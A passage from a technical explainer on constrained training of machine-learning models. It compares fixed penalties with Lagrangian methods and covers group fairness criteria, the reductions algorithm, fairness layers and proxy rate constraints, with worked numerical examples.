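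Writing the threshold as a constraint is not enough to select C. For any value of its multiplier, the ordinary Lagrangian is also lowest at A or B, so plain multiplier updates would switch between the two. The augmented Lagrangian adds a quadratic term that penalises violations. With λ = 0, this term adds 32ρ to A, which exceeds the limit by 8 points, and nothing to B or C, so C has the lowest value once ρ is above about 0.047.

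### The cosine example

Ramirez and colleagues use a smooth version of the same problem, adapted from Degrave and Korshunova (2021), in *Why are machine learning algorithms hard to tune?* The task is to minimise cos x subject to sin x ≤ ε, where x lies between 0 and π/2 and ε between 0 and 1. Over this range of x, the cosine falls while the sine rises, so the best choice is the largest x that the constraint allows, arcsin ε. For ε = 0.5, x is about 0.524 and the loss is 0.866.

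The penalised loss is cos x + β sin x. Its second derivative, −cos x − β sin x, is negative, so the curve is concave and its minimum is at an endpoint. The penalised loss is 1 at x = 0 and β at x = π/2. If β is below 1, the minimum is at π/2, where the sine is 1 and the constraint is violated for every ε. If β is above 1, the minimum is at 0, where the loss is 1. If β = 1, the two endpoints tie. Setting β to the correct multiplier, ε/√(1 − ε²), does not help, because the point where the slope is zero is a maximum. For ε = 0.5, the multiplier is 0.577 and that point is x = 0.524.

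Ramirez and colleagues updated the multiplier with PI control and reached the solution, x = arcsin ε, within 1,000 steps at every threshold they tried, starting from x = 0.5 and λ = 0. When they used plain gradient ascent on the multiplier instead, x either oscillated around the solution or stopped at one end of its range.

Degrave and Korshunova add that developers may never notice such a failure. Most plot only the total loss during training, so when the results jump between two extremes, they conclude that the weight needs more tuning. A trade-off curve can also bulge in some places and not in others, so a slight change in the weight can move training to a distant solution. Developers can't check the curve's shape in advance, because drawing it requires solving the constrained problem at many thresholds.

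### Penalising only the violation

An older kind of penalty, β max(0, g(θ) − c), does use the threshold and is zero for every feasible model. Among the three classifiers, A then has a penalty of 8β and the others have none, so any weight above 3/16 selects C. In the example with (w − 3)², every weight above 4 gives exactly w = 1, whereas the ordinary fixed penalty needs a weight of exactly 4.

*Beyond Distribution Matching* (2026) states a condition under which this always works. There must be multipliers for which the Lagrangian never falls below the best feasible loss, so the duality gap is zero. Any weights larger than those multipliers then give exactly the constrained solutions. The condition is not necessary, since the three classifiers and the cosine example violate it and a fixed penalty still works for them. In the cosine example with ε = 0.5, any weight above 1.73 puts the lowest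 point at arcsin ε, but gradient descent may miss it. With a weight of 2, a run that starts above x = 1.11 moves to π/2.

Squaring the violation makes the penalty smooth but loses this exactness. With (β/2) max(0, w − 1)² in the convex example, the minimum is at w = 1.67 for β = 4 and w = 1.04 for β = 100, and it approaches 1 only as β grows without limit. Ramirez and colleagues criticise only the plain weighted sum, not penalties on violations.

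Training with a penalty can leave a few violations, and so can training with multipliers. Wiedemann, Jacquier and Gonon (2026), in *Neural Slack Variables for Shape Constraints*, fitted a non-decreasing curve to 100 noisy points and checked its slope at 10,000 places. Only 2 of 100 runs with a linear penalty had no violations, even though the program adapted the penalty's weight during training. Plain multipliers also succeeded in 2 runs, and the augmented Lagrangian in 73. On average, violations affected 0.6% of the places with the penalty and 2.0% with plain multipliers. Wiedemann and colleagues attribute them to drift. Once the curve satisfies the constraint, the penalty has no gradient, so later steps to reduce the loss can push the curve back over the limit. The same can happen when a multiplier has fallen to zero.

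### What it costs to find a weight

Even if a suitable penalty weight exists, the developer still has to find it, and each attempt takes a full training run. Ramirez and colleagues illustrated this with a small network for recognising handwritten digits that was required to keep at most 50% of its weights. They started with one penalty weight that was too low and one that was too high, then repeatedly tried the midpoint on a logarithmic scale until the network's density was within one percentage point of 50%.

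| Run | Penalty weight | Density (%) | Training accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.001 | 84.5 | 99.97 |
| 2 | 1 | 25.3 | 99.97 |
| 3 | 0.032 | 68.1 | 99.96 |
| 4 | 0.178 | 54.2 | 100.00 |
| 5 | 0.422 | 39.0 | 100.00 |
| 6 | 0.274 | 46.9 | 99.99 |
| 7 | 0.221 | 50.5 | 99.99 |

The search took seven runs, and a constrained method can do the same job in one. The experiment shows that a chosen density is hard to hit with a fixed penalty weight, but not that missing it did any harm on this task. Accuracy hardly changes with density, so the second run already met the limit with almost no loss of training accuracy, and the seventh slightly exceeded it.

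In the other test by Ramirez and colleagues, fixed penalties did do worse than constraints. A linear classifier had to separate 400 points, half of them in class 0, while giving class 0 an average probability of at least 70%. The researchers tried the same 20 numbers, zero and 19 values from 0.0001 to 100, first as penalty weights and then as dual step sizes. No penalty weight brought the average within a percentage point of 70%. It was 54% at a weight of 1 and 75% at the next value, 2.15. Fifteen of the dual step sizes reached the target, and the other five were too small for the multiplier to grow in time. Accuracy was 84% with the multipliers and 74% with the penalty weight that brought the average closest to 70%.

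Ramirez and colleagues concede that a finer search might find a weight between 1 and 2.15 that works. The multiplier in the successful runs settled at 1.83, which is an obvious candidate. The result is therefore better evidence that the range of good weights is narrow than that no good weight exists. The dual step size, by contrast, affects only how fast training approaches the threshold, so values that differ by a factor of 10,000 gave the same model.

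The multipliers added 5.2% to the training time in this test and 1.6% in the density test. These differences are about as large as the variation between repeated runs, or smaller. Both tests are tiny by current standards, and we can't tell from them how many runs a large model would need. With several requirements, the search grows quickly because the weights interact. Trying every combination of five values for each of three weights takes 125 runs.

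### The case for fixed penalties

Many quantities that developers add to a loss are not requirements. Weight decay, a common penalty on the size of the weights, has no natural threshold, so any threshold a developer chose would be arbitrary. Ramirez and colleagues accept this. They also accept that a fixed penalty is simpler, because it leaves one ordinary loss to minimise with familiar tools, and that moderate tuning often gives an adequate model.

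The problem with bulging trade-off curves may also matter less for large networks. *Revisiting Scalarization in Multi-Task Learning* (2023) shows that when a network is wide enough to fit several tasks at once, the trade-off curve shrinks to a single point, which any choice of weights reaches. Similarly, in the CIFAR-100 experiment of Bosák and colleagues, training without any constraint or penalty met all 9,900 limits on the training data, because the network fitted every class almost perfectly.

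A more serious objection is that constrained problems can be hard to solve. Márquez-Neila, Salzmann and Fua (2017), in *Imposing Hard Constraints on Deep Networks*, trained a network to locate 17 joints of the human body in photographs, with constraints such as equal lengths for the left and right forearms. Their constrained method was no more accurate than penalties, took 10 to 100 times as long, and did not satisfy the constraints exactly even on the training data. They blamed the poor accuracy on enforcing a different subset of the constraints each time. Most of the extra time went into solving large systems of equations at every step, so this result does not apply directly to gradient descent-ascent.

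More recent comparisons are also mixed. Spoor, Serra-Gómez and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Practical Understanding of Lagrangian Methods in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, studied simulated robots that learn by trial and error to earn rewards while keeping a safety cost below a limit. They carried out 2,480 training runs and compared automatic multiplier updates, including plain gradient ascent and PI control, with the best of 25 fixed weights. With a cost limit of 10, plain gradient ascent met the limit on all four navigation tasks, the best fixed weight on two and PI control on one. With a limit of 25, PI control met it on three, the fixed weight on two and plain gradient ascent on one. No method was consistently best, though the best weight varied greatly between tasks, so a developer using fixed weights would have to repeat the search for each one.

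Bosák and colleagues report the most striking failure of constrained training. They trained networks to solve three physics equations. The loss measured how far the network's output was from satisfying the equation, and the constraints capped its error on the boundary at 0.0001. Networks trained with the best fixed penalty exceeded the cap on all three equations, by 0.0085, 0.49 and about 80. The constrained method came within 0.0002 of the cap every time, and on two equations its loss was as low as the fixed penalty's or much lower. But on the third, the Helmholtz equation for waves, its loss was about 4,010, compared with 0.153 for the fixed penalty. A network that output zero everywhere would satisfy the boundary condition perfectly and have a loss of about 6,950. The constrained network met its requirement but learned little of the equation, so the penalised network was probably more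 useful, even though it slightly violated the cap.

Ramirez and colleagues answer such objections by arguing that the penalised problem is just as noisy and non-convex, and that using a penalty only moves the difficulty into choosing its weight. That is fair when no weight works well, but one did on the Helmholtz equation. Kliachkin and colleagues note that constrained training of deep networks still has no standard, widely accepted method, so a developer who switches from penalties takes on some risk.

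### Accountability

Ramirez and colleagues also argue that constraints make a developer's choices easier to scrutinise, which would be true even if good penalty weights were easy to find. A threshold such as "at most 0.1% harmful answers" is a claim about the finished model that other people can check and dispute. Raising it to 0.2% is a visible change, while lowering a penalty weight from 2 to 1.5 may relax the requirement just as much but looks like routine tuning. In their example, a classifier is supposed to have no gap between groups, but the developer accepts a small gap in return for accuracy and gives only the accuracy in the final report.

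Thresholds also have units that people outside the training team understand. *LACONIC* (2026) trains a language model to maximise reward while its answers average at most B tokens (words or pieces of words). Someone who knows how long users will wait can choose B, but would have no basis for choosing a penalty weight, because its effect depends on the scale of the reward.

This is a good argument for stating thresholds, but it doesn't show which training method to use. A company could publish a limit of 0.1%, train with fixed penalties and reject every model that exceeds the limit. It would be as accountable as a company that used multipliers, though it might need more training runs. A company that trains with multipliers must still test the resulting model, since PI control missed the stricter limit on three of the four navigation tasks.

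### Building the requirement into the model

Some requirements are simple enough that the developer can make violations impossible. Ramirez and colleagues recommend this wherever the problem's structure allows it. One way is to project the parameters after each training step, as in the earlier example of a limit on the length of the weight vector.

Reparameterisation can also enforce a constraint, by writing the model in terms of new parameters that can take any value. For the constraint w ≤ 1, we can set w = 1 − u² and train u instead. The loss (w − 3)² becomes (u² + 2)², which is lowest at u = 0, where w = 1. Some networks apply the same idea by restricting the signs of their weights so that the output can only rise as the input increases. In the test by Wiedemann and colleagues, such a network never violated the constraint in 100 runs, and it fitted the data better than the penalty and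 multiplier methods did. They caution that designs of this kind exist only for a few elementary requirements and can be harder to train.

If the requirement applies to each output, the developer can add a final layer that corrects the output. *Pinet* (2025) projects the network's raw output onto a convex set of allowed values. Suppose a model divides a budget between two projects, so the shares must be non-negative and add up to at most 1. A raw output of (0.9, 0.5) exceeds the budget by 0.4, and the nearest allowed point is (0.7, 0.3). The layer stays in place during training, so the network learns with the correction included. *HardNet* (2024) proves that its own version of this layer need not reduce the range of functions a network can approximate.

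Projection affects training because it can map different raw outputs to the same point. The raw output (1.0, 0.6) also becomes (0.7, 0.3), so moving from one raw output to the other does not change the projected output, and the gradient in that direction is zero. *Soft-Radial Projection for Constrained End-to-End Learning* (2026) avoids this by mapping outputs to points strictly inside the allowed set. A more basic limitation is that many non-linear requirements have no projection that a program can compute quickly. In *HardNet++*, Goertzen, Alim and colleagues (2026) handle these by repeatedly approximating the constraints with linear ones and adjusting the output a little each time. They prove that under certain regularity conditions the output meets the constraints to any desired accuracy.

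An output layer of this kind corrects one prediction at a time. It cannot enforce a limit on the gap between two groups' error rates, because that gap depends on many predictions and on their correct answers, which the model does not have when it makes a prediction.

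## Fairness criteria as constraints on groups

Someone has to decide which rates to compare before a developer can limit the gap between groups. Suppose a company knows which of 200 past job applicants were suitable, and tests a classifier by having it select some of the 200 for interview.

| | Group 1 | Group 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Applicants | 100 | 100 |
| Qualified | 50 | 20 |
| Qualified and selected | 40 | 12 |
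| Unqualified and selected | 10 | 8 |
| Selected in total | 50 | 20 |

### Three gaps from one table

Demographic parity means that every group has the same rate of positive predictions. Writing h = 1 when the classifier selects someone, the condition is

P(h = 1 | group s) = P(h = 1) for every group s

The classifier selects 50% of Group 1 and 20% of Group 2, so the gap is 30 percentage points.

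Equal opportunity compares only the qualified applicants. Their chance of selection, the true-positive rate, is 40/50 = 80% in Group 1 and 12/20 = 60% in Group 2, a gap of 20 points. Equalised odds adds the same condition for the unqualified:

P(h = 1 | group s, label y) = P(h = 1 | label y) for every group s and both labels y

The false-positive rates are 10/50 = 20% and 8/80 = 10%, so this second gap is 10 points. If we report the larger of the two gaps, as is common, the equalised-odds gap is 20 points.

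*A Reductions Approach to Fair Classification* (Agarwal, Beygelzimer and colleagues, 2018) describes two known flaws of demographic parity. It allows a classifier to be accurate on one group and random on another, as long as it selects both at the same rate. The company could reach parity by interviewing 50 members of Group 2 at random, of whom about 10 would be qualified and 40 unqualified. Demographic parity also rules out a perfect classifier, which would select 50% of Group 1 and 20% of Group 2. Hardt and colleagues proposed equalised odds in 2016 to avoid both problems, but this criterion depends on the labels being accurate. If past managers underrated good workers from Group 2, those workers count as unqualified and equalised odds does not protect them.

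### The four-fifths rule

The best-known numerical test of this kind is the four-fifths rule from US employment law. Four federal agencies, including the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), adopted it in 1978 as part of their guidelines on selecting staff (29 CFR 1607.4(D); EEOC, 2024). If the selection rate for any race, sex or ethnic group is less than four-fifths of the highest group's rate, the agencies will generally regard this as evidence of adverse impact.

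Group 2's rate is 20/50 = 40% of Group 1's, so the classifier fails. It would have to select at least 40 members of Group 2 to pass. Because the rule uses a ratio, a given gap between rates is more likely to fail when the rates are low. Rates of 90% and 75% pass with a gap of 15 points, while rates of 5% and 3% fail with a gap of 2 points.

The rule is only a guide for enforcement. A smaller difference can still count as adverse impact if it is both statistically and practically significant, and a larger one may not count if the numbers are small. If an employer hires three of ten applicants from one group and two of ten from another, the ratio is 67%, but one more hire from the second group would remove the difference. Under the guidelines, an employer can also justify a procedure with adverse impact by showing that it is a valid test for the job.

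The guidelines may not last much longer. In *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII* (2026), the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel concluded that they are unconstitutional because they allow liability for unequal outcomes regardless of the employer's likely intent, and so push employers towards decisions based on race. According to the National Law Review's *The EEOC’s Regulatory Agenda* (2026), the EEOC planned to rescind its interpretive guidelines in November 2026, effective January 2027. The statute behind them stays in force, so private plaintiffs and state agencies can still challenge practices with a disparate impact.

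In its legal opinion, the Office of Legal Counsel argues that even a neutral-looking measure is intentional discrimination if its purpose is to alter racial balance. On that reasoning, a US employer could face a legal challenge for training a hiring model under a constraint that equalises selection rates between races.

### One form for many criteria

Agarwal and colleagues write these criteria in a single form,

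Mμ(h) ≤ c

where μ(h) is a list of averages, M is a matrix of coefficients and c is a list of thresholds. For demographic parity, the averages are the selection rates of Group 1, Group 2 and all applicants together, so μ(h) = (0.50, 0.20, 0.35). Each row of M combines them into one inequality. With a threshold of 0.05 on how far each group may be from the overall rate, the classifier violates two of the four.

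| Row of M | Row times μ(h) | Threshold | Met? |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0, −1) | 0.50 − 0.35 = 0.15 | 0.05 | No |
| (−1, 0, 1) | 0.35 − 0.50 = −0.15 | 0.05 | Yes |
| (0, 1, −1) | 0.20 − 0.35 = −0.15 | 0.05 | Yes |
| (0, −1, 1) | 0.35 − 0.20 = 0.15 | 0.05 | No |

Equalised odds needs six averages and eight rows because it treats the qualified and the unqualified separately. The four-fifths rule can also be written in this form. With a threshold of zero, the row (0.8, −1, 0) requires Group 2's rate to be at least 80% of Group 1's, and the row (−1, 0.8, 0) requires Group 1's rate to be at least 80% of Group 2's.

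Calibration does not fit this framework, because each average in μ(h) must be taken over a set of cases that does not depend on the classifier, such as all members of Group 2. A score is calibrated within groups if, for example, 70% of the applicants with a score of 70% are qualified in every group. The counterpart for yes-or-no decisions is predictive parity, which requires the same share of selected applicants to be qualified in each group. This share is the classifier's precision, which is 40/50 = 80% for Group 1 and 12/20 = 60% for Group 2. Precision does not meet the requirement because it is an average over the selected applicants, who differ from one classifier to another.

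A fixed minimum for precision can still be rearranged to fit the form. Precision of at least 70% means that 0.7 × (unqualified selected) − 0.3 × (qualified selected) is at most zero, and both counts are over fixed sets. The form excludes a requirement that two groups have equal precision when the level is not fixed before training.

### Why criteria conflict

Imposing every criterion at once usually fails when the groups have different base rates, meaning different shares of qualified applicants (here, 50% and 20%).

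Suppose we change the classifier to satisfy equalised odds by selecting 80% of the qualified and 20% of the unqualified applicants in both groups. In Group 1 it still selects 40 qualified and 10 unqualified applicants. In Group 2 it selects 16 of the 20 qualified and 16 of the 80 unqualified. Precision is 80% in Group 1 and 50% in Group 2. The selection rates are 50% and 32%, so the classifier also fails the four-fifths rule.

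The conflict remains at other rates. With a true-positive rate t and a false-positive rate f in both groups, the classifier selects 0.5t + 0.5f of Group 1 and 0.2t + 0.8f of Group 2. The difference, 0.3(t − f), is zero only if t = f, when the classifier selects qualified and unqualified people equally often and is therefore useless. Precision depends on the ratio of qualified to unqualified people among those selected, which is t/f in Group 1 and t/(4f) in Group 2. These ratios differ unless the classifier makes no false-positive errors or selects nobody who is qualified. Chouldechova described this conflict between predictive parity and equal error rates in 2017.

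Kleinberg and colleagues proved a similar result for scores. Let x be the average score of qualified applicants and z the average score of unqualified ones, and suppose both are the same in the two groups. If the scores are calibrated, each group's average score must equal its base rate:

0.5x + 0.5z = 0.5 in Group 1

0.2x + 0.8z = 0.2 in Group 2

The only solution is x = 1 and z = 0, which is perfect prediction. Any less accurate score must either be miscalibrated for some group or give similar people in different groups different average scores.

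These results concern exact equality, and a developer can often satisfy looser versions of the criteria together. For example, the classifier with rates of 80% and 20% has no equalised-odds gap, and its demographic-parity gap of 18 points is within a 20-point limit. Agarwal and colleagues note that their algorithm's guarantees become vacuous when the limits contradict each other. Mathematics alone cannot determine which criterion to relax. A qualified applicant has most reason to care about the true-positive rate, while an employer who pays for each interview may care more about precision.

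### Mixing two models with a coin flip

In the earlier example of three classifiers, model A had an error of 10% and a gap of 20 points, and model B had an error of 12% and a gap of 4 points. Model C, with 11.5% and 11 points, was the best single model under a limit of 12 points. We can get a lower error than C within the same limit by flipping a fair coin for each applicant and using A on heads and B on tails. The expected error is (10 + 12)/2 = 11% and the expected gap is (20 + 4)/2 = 12 points, which just meets the limit.

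A randomised classifier draws one model at random from a set for each prediction. By mixing A and B with different odds, we can reach every point on the straight line between them. This line replaces the part of the trade-off curve that bulged upwards at C, which removes the duality gap. At a multiplier of 0.125, the Lagrangian is 11 for both A and B, which equals the error of the mixture. With single models only, the best feasible error was 11.5 and the gap was 0.5.

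This works because errors and selection rates average exactly. If A's gap favoured one group and B's favoured the other, the gaps would partly cancel, and the mixture's gap would be (20 − 4)/2 = 8 points. Precision does not average this way. Suppose one classifier selects 10 people, of whom 9 are qualified (90% precision), and another selects 90, of whom 45 are qualified (50%). An equal mixture of the two selects 50 people on average, 27 of them qualified, so its precision is about 54%, not the 70% average of the two precisions.

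With a mixture of models, the same applicant could apply twice and get different answers, which a company may find hard to defend to someone it rejected. Later methods reduce the number of models in the mixture or replace it with a single deterministic model.

### The reductions algorithm

Agarwal and colleagues use randomised classifiers to turn fair classification into a series of ordinary training runs. Their algorithm works with any learner that accepts weighted examples, such as logistic regression or decision trees, and it doesn't require changing the learner to handle the fairness constraint.

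The starting point is the Lagrangian with one multiplier per row of M. For demographic parity, each group has one multiplier for a rate that is too high and another for a rate that is too low. Let λ_s be the first minus the second, and let p_s be the share of training examples that belong to group s. Selecting one more member of group s raises the group's rate by an amount proportional to 1/p_s, and it also raises the overall rate. The effect on the Lagrangian can therefore be written as a cost on each individual example:

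cost of predicting 0 = 1 if the correct label is 1, otherwise 0

cost of predicting 1 = (1 if the correct label is 0, otherwise 0) + λ_s/p_s − (sum of λ over all groups)

The learner then trains on a modified data set in which each example's label is the prediction with the lower loss, and its weight is the difference between the two predictions' losses.

After training, the program updates the multipliers by exponentiated gradient. It keeps a running total θ_k for each constraint, adds η times the constraint's excess to it, and computes

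λ_k = B exp(θ_k) / (1 + Σⱼ exp(θⱼ))

where B is an upper limit on the sum of the multipliers. The exponentials keep every multiplier positive, so no projection is necessary.

For the applicants in the table, with a threshold of 0.05, B = 10 and η = 0.5, all four totals start at zero, so every multiplier starts at 2. The two multipliers for each group cancel, so the first round is ordinary training. If that round produces the classifier in the table, the excesses are 0.10 for the two violated constraints and −0.20 for the other two. The multipliers become about 2.14 and 1.84, which gives λ₁ = 0.3 and λ₂ = −0.3. Since each group makes up half of the data, selecting a member of Group 1 now adds 0.6 to that example's loss, and selecting a member of Group 2 subtracts 0.6.

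| Applicant | Cost of rejecting | Cost of selecting | Label in round 2 | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group 1, qualified | 1 | 0.6 | Select | 0.4 |
| Group 1, unqualified | 0 | 1.6 | Reject | 1.6 |
| Group 2, qualified | 1 | −0.6 | Select | 1.6 |
| Group 2, unqualified | 0 | 0.4 | Reject | 0.4 |

The labels are still correct, but mistakes on qualified members of Group 2 now count four times as much as mistakes on qualified members of Group 1. If the second classifier had the same selection rates as the first, the extra penalty would grow to about 1.2 and some labels would flip. The total penalty would then be slightly lower for rejecting a qualified member of Group 1 than for selecting them, and slightly lower for selecting an unqualified member of Group 2 than for rejecting them.

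The output is the mixture of all the classifiers trained so far, each with equal probability. In the example with models A and B, switching between the models was a problem for plain multipliers. Here it is useful, because if training alternates between the two, their average is the solution.

### The stopping rule and the guarantee

The algorithm treats training as a game in which one player chooses the classifiers and the other chooses the multipliers. After each round, it checks how much each player could gain by switching from the average of its choices so far to its best alternative. The multiplier player's best alternative is to put all of B on the most violated constraint, or to set every multiplier to zero if the mixture of classifiers is feasible. The classifier player's best alternative is the single model that the learner finds when it trains against the averaged multipliers. The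 algorithm stops when neither player could gain more than a chosen tolerance ν.

When the algorithm stops, the mixture's true error exceeds that of the best feasible mixture by at most 2ν plus sampling error. Each constraint is violated by at most (1 + 2ν)/B, again plus sampling error. The sampling error in a constraint is typically proportional to one over the square root of the number of examples in the relevant group, so small groups have the weakest guarantee.

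Agarwal and colleagues also bound the number of rounds, which for demographic parity between two groups is at most 16B² ln(5)/ν². Reducing the optimisation error to about one percentage point on the constraints and two on the error rate requires B = 100 and ν = 0.01, which gives a bound of about 2.6 billion training runs. This is a worst case, and the program may well stop far sooner, but the theorem is of little help in planning a real project. It also assumes that the learner always finds the classifier with the lowest weighted error, which practical learners only approximate.

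A developer who wants a single model can use a grid search instead. With two groups and demographic parity, the extra costs for the groups must balance, so setting one determines the other. The developer trains a model for each of a range of values and picks the one with the preferred trade-off. With four groups, the search has three dimensions for demographic parity and six for equalised odds, which Agarwal and colleagues consider too computationally demanding.

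### The 2018 experiments

Agarwal and colleagues tested the method on four data sets that were standard at the time. They used logistic regression and boosted decision trees as the learners and held back a quarter of each data set for testing.

| Data set | Examples | Prediction | Groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adult income | 48,842 | Earns over $50,000 | Gender; also gender and race combined |
| COMPAS | 7,918 | Reoffends | Black and white defendants |
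| Law school | 20,649 | Passes the bar exam | Black and white students |
| Dutch census | 60,420 | Has a prestigious occupation | Gender |

They compared it with three earlier methods. Reweighting changes the weights of the training examples to remove the link between group and label, and relabelling changes the labels of cases near the decision boundary. The third method, by Hardt and colleagues, adjusts the scores of a trained classifier and requires each person's group as an input when making a prediction.

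The reductions algorithm matched or beat all three alternatives, within statistical uncertainty. Reweighting often left substantial gaps. Relabelling often gave models that could have been improved on both error and fairness. Adjusting the finished classifier removed the gaps, but sometimes with higher error than the reductions algorithm had at a similar gap. Almost every method reduced unfairness with little loss of accuracy, with the Dutch census as the main exception, so most of the tests were not very demanding.

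These results are now mainly of historical interest, because the learners and data sets were small. The algorithm's code is in Fairlearn, which Kliachkin and colleagues list among the major fairness toolkits. But neither their comparison of constrained training for neural networks nor the 2026 tests of the output layer described below included the algorithm, so it is unclear how it would compare with current methods for deep networks. It has a clear disadvantage there because it must train a new model in every round, while gradient descent-ascent updates one network throughout.

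### Constraining group losses

Selection rates, like error rates, provide no useful gradient. Donini and colleagues avoided this problem in 2018 by constraining the average loss of each group. *General Fair Empirical Risk Minimization*, by Oneto, Donini and Pontil, extends the idea to numerical predictions and to characteristics such as age, which they divide into intervals. They calculate each group's average loss separately for each range of correct answers, then limit the sum of the differences between groups.

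With two groups, yes-or-no labels and a loss of 1 for each mistake, a threshold of zero gives exactly equalised odds. In the table, the loss on qualified applicants is 20% in Group 1 and 40% in Group 2, the same 20-point gap as before. This loss makes the problem non-convex, so Oneto and colleagues replace it in the constraint with a linear one. The constraint then compares average scores instead of decisions. If the score is a weighted sum of features, w·x, the condition for qualified applicants in two groups is

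|w·(u₁ − u₂)| ≤ ε

where u₁ and u₂ are the average feature vectors of the qualified applicants in each group. With ε = 0, the model must ignore the direction in which the two averages differ. Training is then a convex problem, and both the excess loss and the excess unfairness shrink roughly with the square root of the number of examples.

That guarantee applies to average scores, and groups with equal averages can still receive unequal decisions. Suppose four people in one group score 0.6, 0.6, 0.6 and 0.2, and four in another score 0.9, 0.4, 0.4 and 0.3. Both averages are 0.5, but if the company selects everyone above 0.5, it takes three people from the first group and one from the second. Oneto and colleagues prove that the linear version works well when the difference between the two measures of unfairness is small, and a developer can check on the data whether it is.

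A developer who needs a particular limit on selection rates cannot rely on a constraint on losses to deliver it. In experiments on US census data, Kliachkin and colleagues trained a small network to predict whether people in Oklahoma earned more than $50,000, with a limit on the difference in loss between white and non-white people. In the data, 30.8% of white people and 20.7% of non-white people earned more than that amount. The best compromise came from a smoothed version of the augmented Lagrangian method, which met the limit on the training data. On new data, the gap in positive predictions was 19.6 points with unconstrained training and still 16.6 points with this method. The average of the gaps in true-positive and false-positive rates fell further, from 31.0 to 21.6 points, and the error rate rose from 20.9% to 22.3%.

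### A layer that enforces fairness

Earlier output layers correct one prediction at a time, so they cannot control a gap between groups. Troxell, Roemer and Montúfar (2026), in *Differentiable Optimization Layers for Guaranteed Fairness in Deep Learning*, correct a whole batch of predictions together. Their fairness layer replaces the network's raw outputs for the batch with the closest set of outputs in which the groups' averages differ by at most ε.

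Suppose a batch contains 80 people from one group with an average score of 0.60 and 20 from another with an average of 0.40, and ε is 0.02. The layer has to reduce the gap between the averages by 0.18. If it minimises the sum of squared changes, it lowers every score in the larger group by 0.036 and raises every score in the smaller group by 0.144. The smaller group's scores change four times as much because shifting its average affects fewer people.

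Like the output layers described earlier, the fairness layer stays in place during training. Once the constraint is active, the layer removes only the part of the gradient that would change the gap. Troxell and colleagues compared this with training an ordinary network and correcting its outputs afterwards. They used five network designs and two tasks, recognising smiles in the CelebA photographs and judging whether people in the FairFace photographs were over 30. Training with the layer gave higher accuracy in every case, by 0.5 to 3.0 percentage points on smiles and 0.3 to 4.3 on age.

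The layer also beat fixed penalties by a huge margin, but that comparison is less informative. The groups' average outputs had to agree to within 0.001 on CelebA and 0.0001 on FairFace, and penalties strong enough to achieve this left accuracy at about 50% and 55%. This suggests that the networks had learned almost nothing. Penalties might have done better under a looser limit. On 32 synthetic data sets, the layer had the lowest loss in 22 to 27 cases, depending on the batch sizes, and did worse on some where predictions had to stay within a narrow range.

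Small batches are difficult because one or two people can dominate a group's average, and a batch may contain nobody from one of the groups. To handle such batches, Troxell and colleagues keep updating a multiplier after training. Each batch may exceed the limit ε on the gap, with a penalty set by the multiplier. The gap averaged over batches is asymptotically at most ε. This average matches the gap for everyone combined only if the mix of groups stays stable from batch to batch.

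The guarantee in the title applies to average scores, so the problem shown by the example with four people in each group arises here too. The layer also needs each person's group as an input when it makes a prediction, which the reductions algorithm does not require. The layer can't enforce equalised odds on new applicants, because that would require knowing which of them are qualified. A person's score also depends on who else is in the batch.

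### What group constraints leave out

A model can treat two groups equally on average but treat subgroups within them very differently. Suppose a classifier selects the following numbers of applicants.

| | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|
| Under 40 | 40 of 50 | 10 of 50 |
| 40 and over | 10 of 50 | 40 of 50 |

The classifier selects 50% of men, 50% of women, and 50% of each age group, so demographic parity holds exactly for gender and for age. But it selects 80% of younger men and only 20% of younger women.

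The direct remedy is to add a constraint for each combination, as Agarwal and colleagues did for gender and race in the adult income data. The number of combinations grows quickly, and ten yes-or-no characteristics already define 1,024 subgroups. In theory, the reductions algorithm handles this growth well, because its bound on the number of rounds grows only logarithmically with the number of constraints. Going from 2 groups to 1,024 multiplies the bound by less than five. The harder problem is a lack of data. The census benchmark of Kliachkin and colleagues can define up to 5.7 billion subgroups, far more than the population of the United States, and even subgroups with a few members are too small to estimate their rates reliably.

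Constraints on groups also don't determine which individuals within a group benefit. In the first table, the company could meet equal opportunity by selecting four more qualified members of Group 2, which would raise that group's rate to 16/20 = 80%. Any four of the eight it had rejected would satisfy the constraint, whether the strongest candidates or the weakest. The company could also meet it without helping anyone, by rejecting ten more qualified members of Group 1 to lower that group's rate to 60%.

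## Proxy constraints for rates that have no useful gradient

Most of the group criteria in the previous section limit a rate, such as the share of qualified applicants a classifier selects. The reductions algorithm works with rates because it trains a new model in every round and doesn't need the gradient of the constraint. Gradient descent-ascent needs that gradient, which is almost always zero for a rate.

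### Why a rate is flat

A classifier computes a score f_θ(x) and predicts "yes" if the score is at least zero. Its positive rate on a data set D is

p⁺(D) = (number of cases in D with f_θ(x) ≥ 0) / (number of cases in D)

Suppose four applicants have scores of 2, 0.4, −0.2 and −1.5, so the rate is 50%. Adding 0.1 to every score leaves the rate unchanged, but adding 0.2 instead brings the third applicant to zero, and the rate jumps to 75%. Between jumps the rate is constant, so its gradient is zero. The multiplier can therefore keep rising while the model violates the constraint without ever changing the model, as with the switched-off unit described earlier.

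Cotter, Jiang and colleagues (2018), in *Optimization with Non-Differentiable Constraints*, define a rate constraint as a limit on a weighted sum of positive and negative rates, each over a data set the developer chooses:

Σₖ (αₖ p⁺(Dₖ) + βₖ p⁻(Dₖ)) ≤ c

where p⁻ = 1 − p⁺ and no weight is negative. This form covers much more than fairness. A company that will send catalogues to 10% of its customers can hold the positive rate at 10%, and it needs no labels to do so.

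A developer with many noisily labelled examples and a few carefully labelled ones can train on the noisy examples while requiring a minimum accuracy on the others. Cotter and colleagues tried this at Google with 70,874 noisy examples and 1,814 carefully labelled ones, with a target of at least 67% accuracy on the latter. Training on the noisy examples alone missed that target by three percentage points, while training on the carefully labelled ones alone raised the error on noisy test data from 35.4% to 39.3%. The constrained model met the target with an error of 35.6% on the noisy test data.

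The way a constraint is written can lead to bad solutions. If a constraint caps each group's false-positive rate at 125% of the overall rate, training can loosen the cap by raising the overall rate. Cotter and colleagues therefore usually prefer a fixed margin in percentage points.

### What happens when a smooth stand-in replaces the rate

The obvious remedy is to replace the jump at zero with a smooth or sloping function. For a score s, the sigmoid 1/(1 + e⁻ˢ) rises gradually from 0 to 1. The hinge max(0, 1 + s) is zero up to s = −1 and then rises linearly. The hinge is never below the 0-or-1 decision, so its average is an upper bound on the positive rate.

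| Scores of four applicants | True rate | Sigmoid average | Hinge average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2, 0.4, −0.2, −1.5 | 50% | 53% | 130% |
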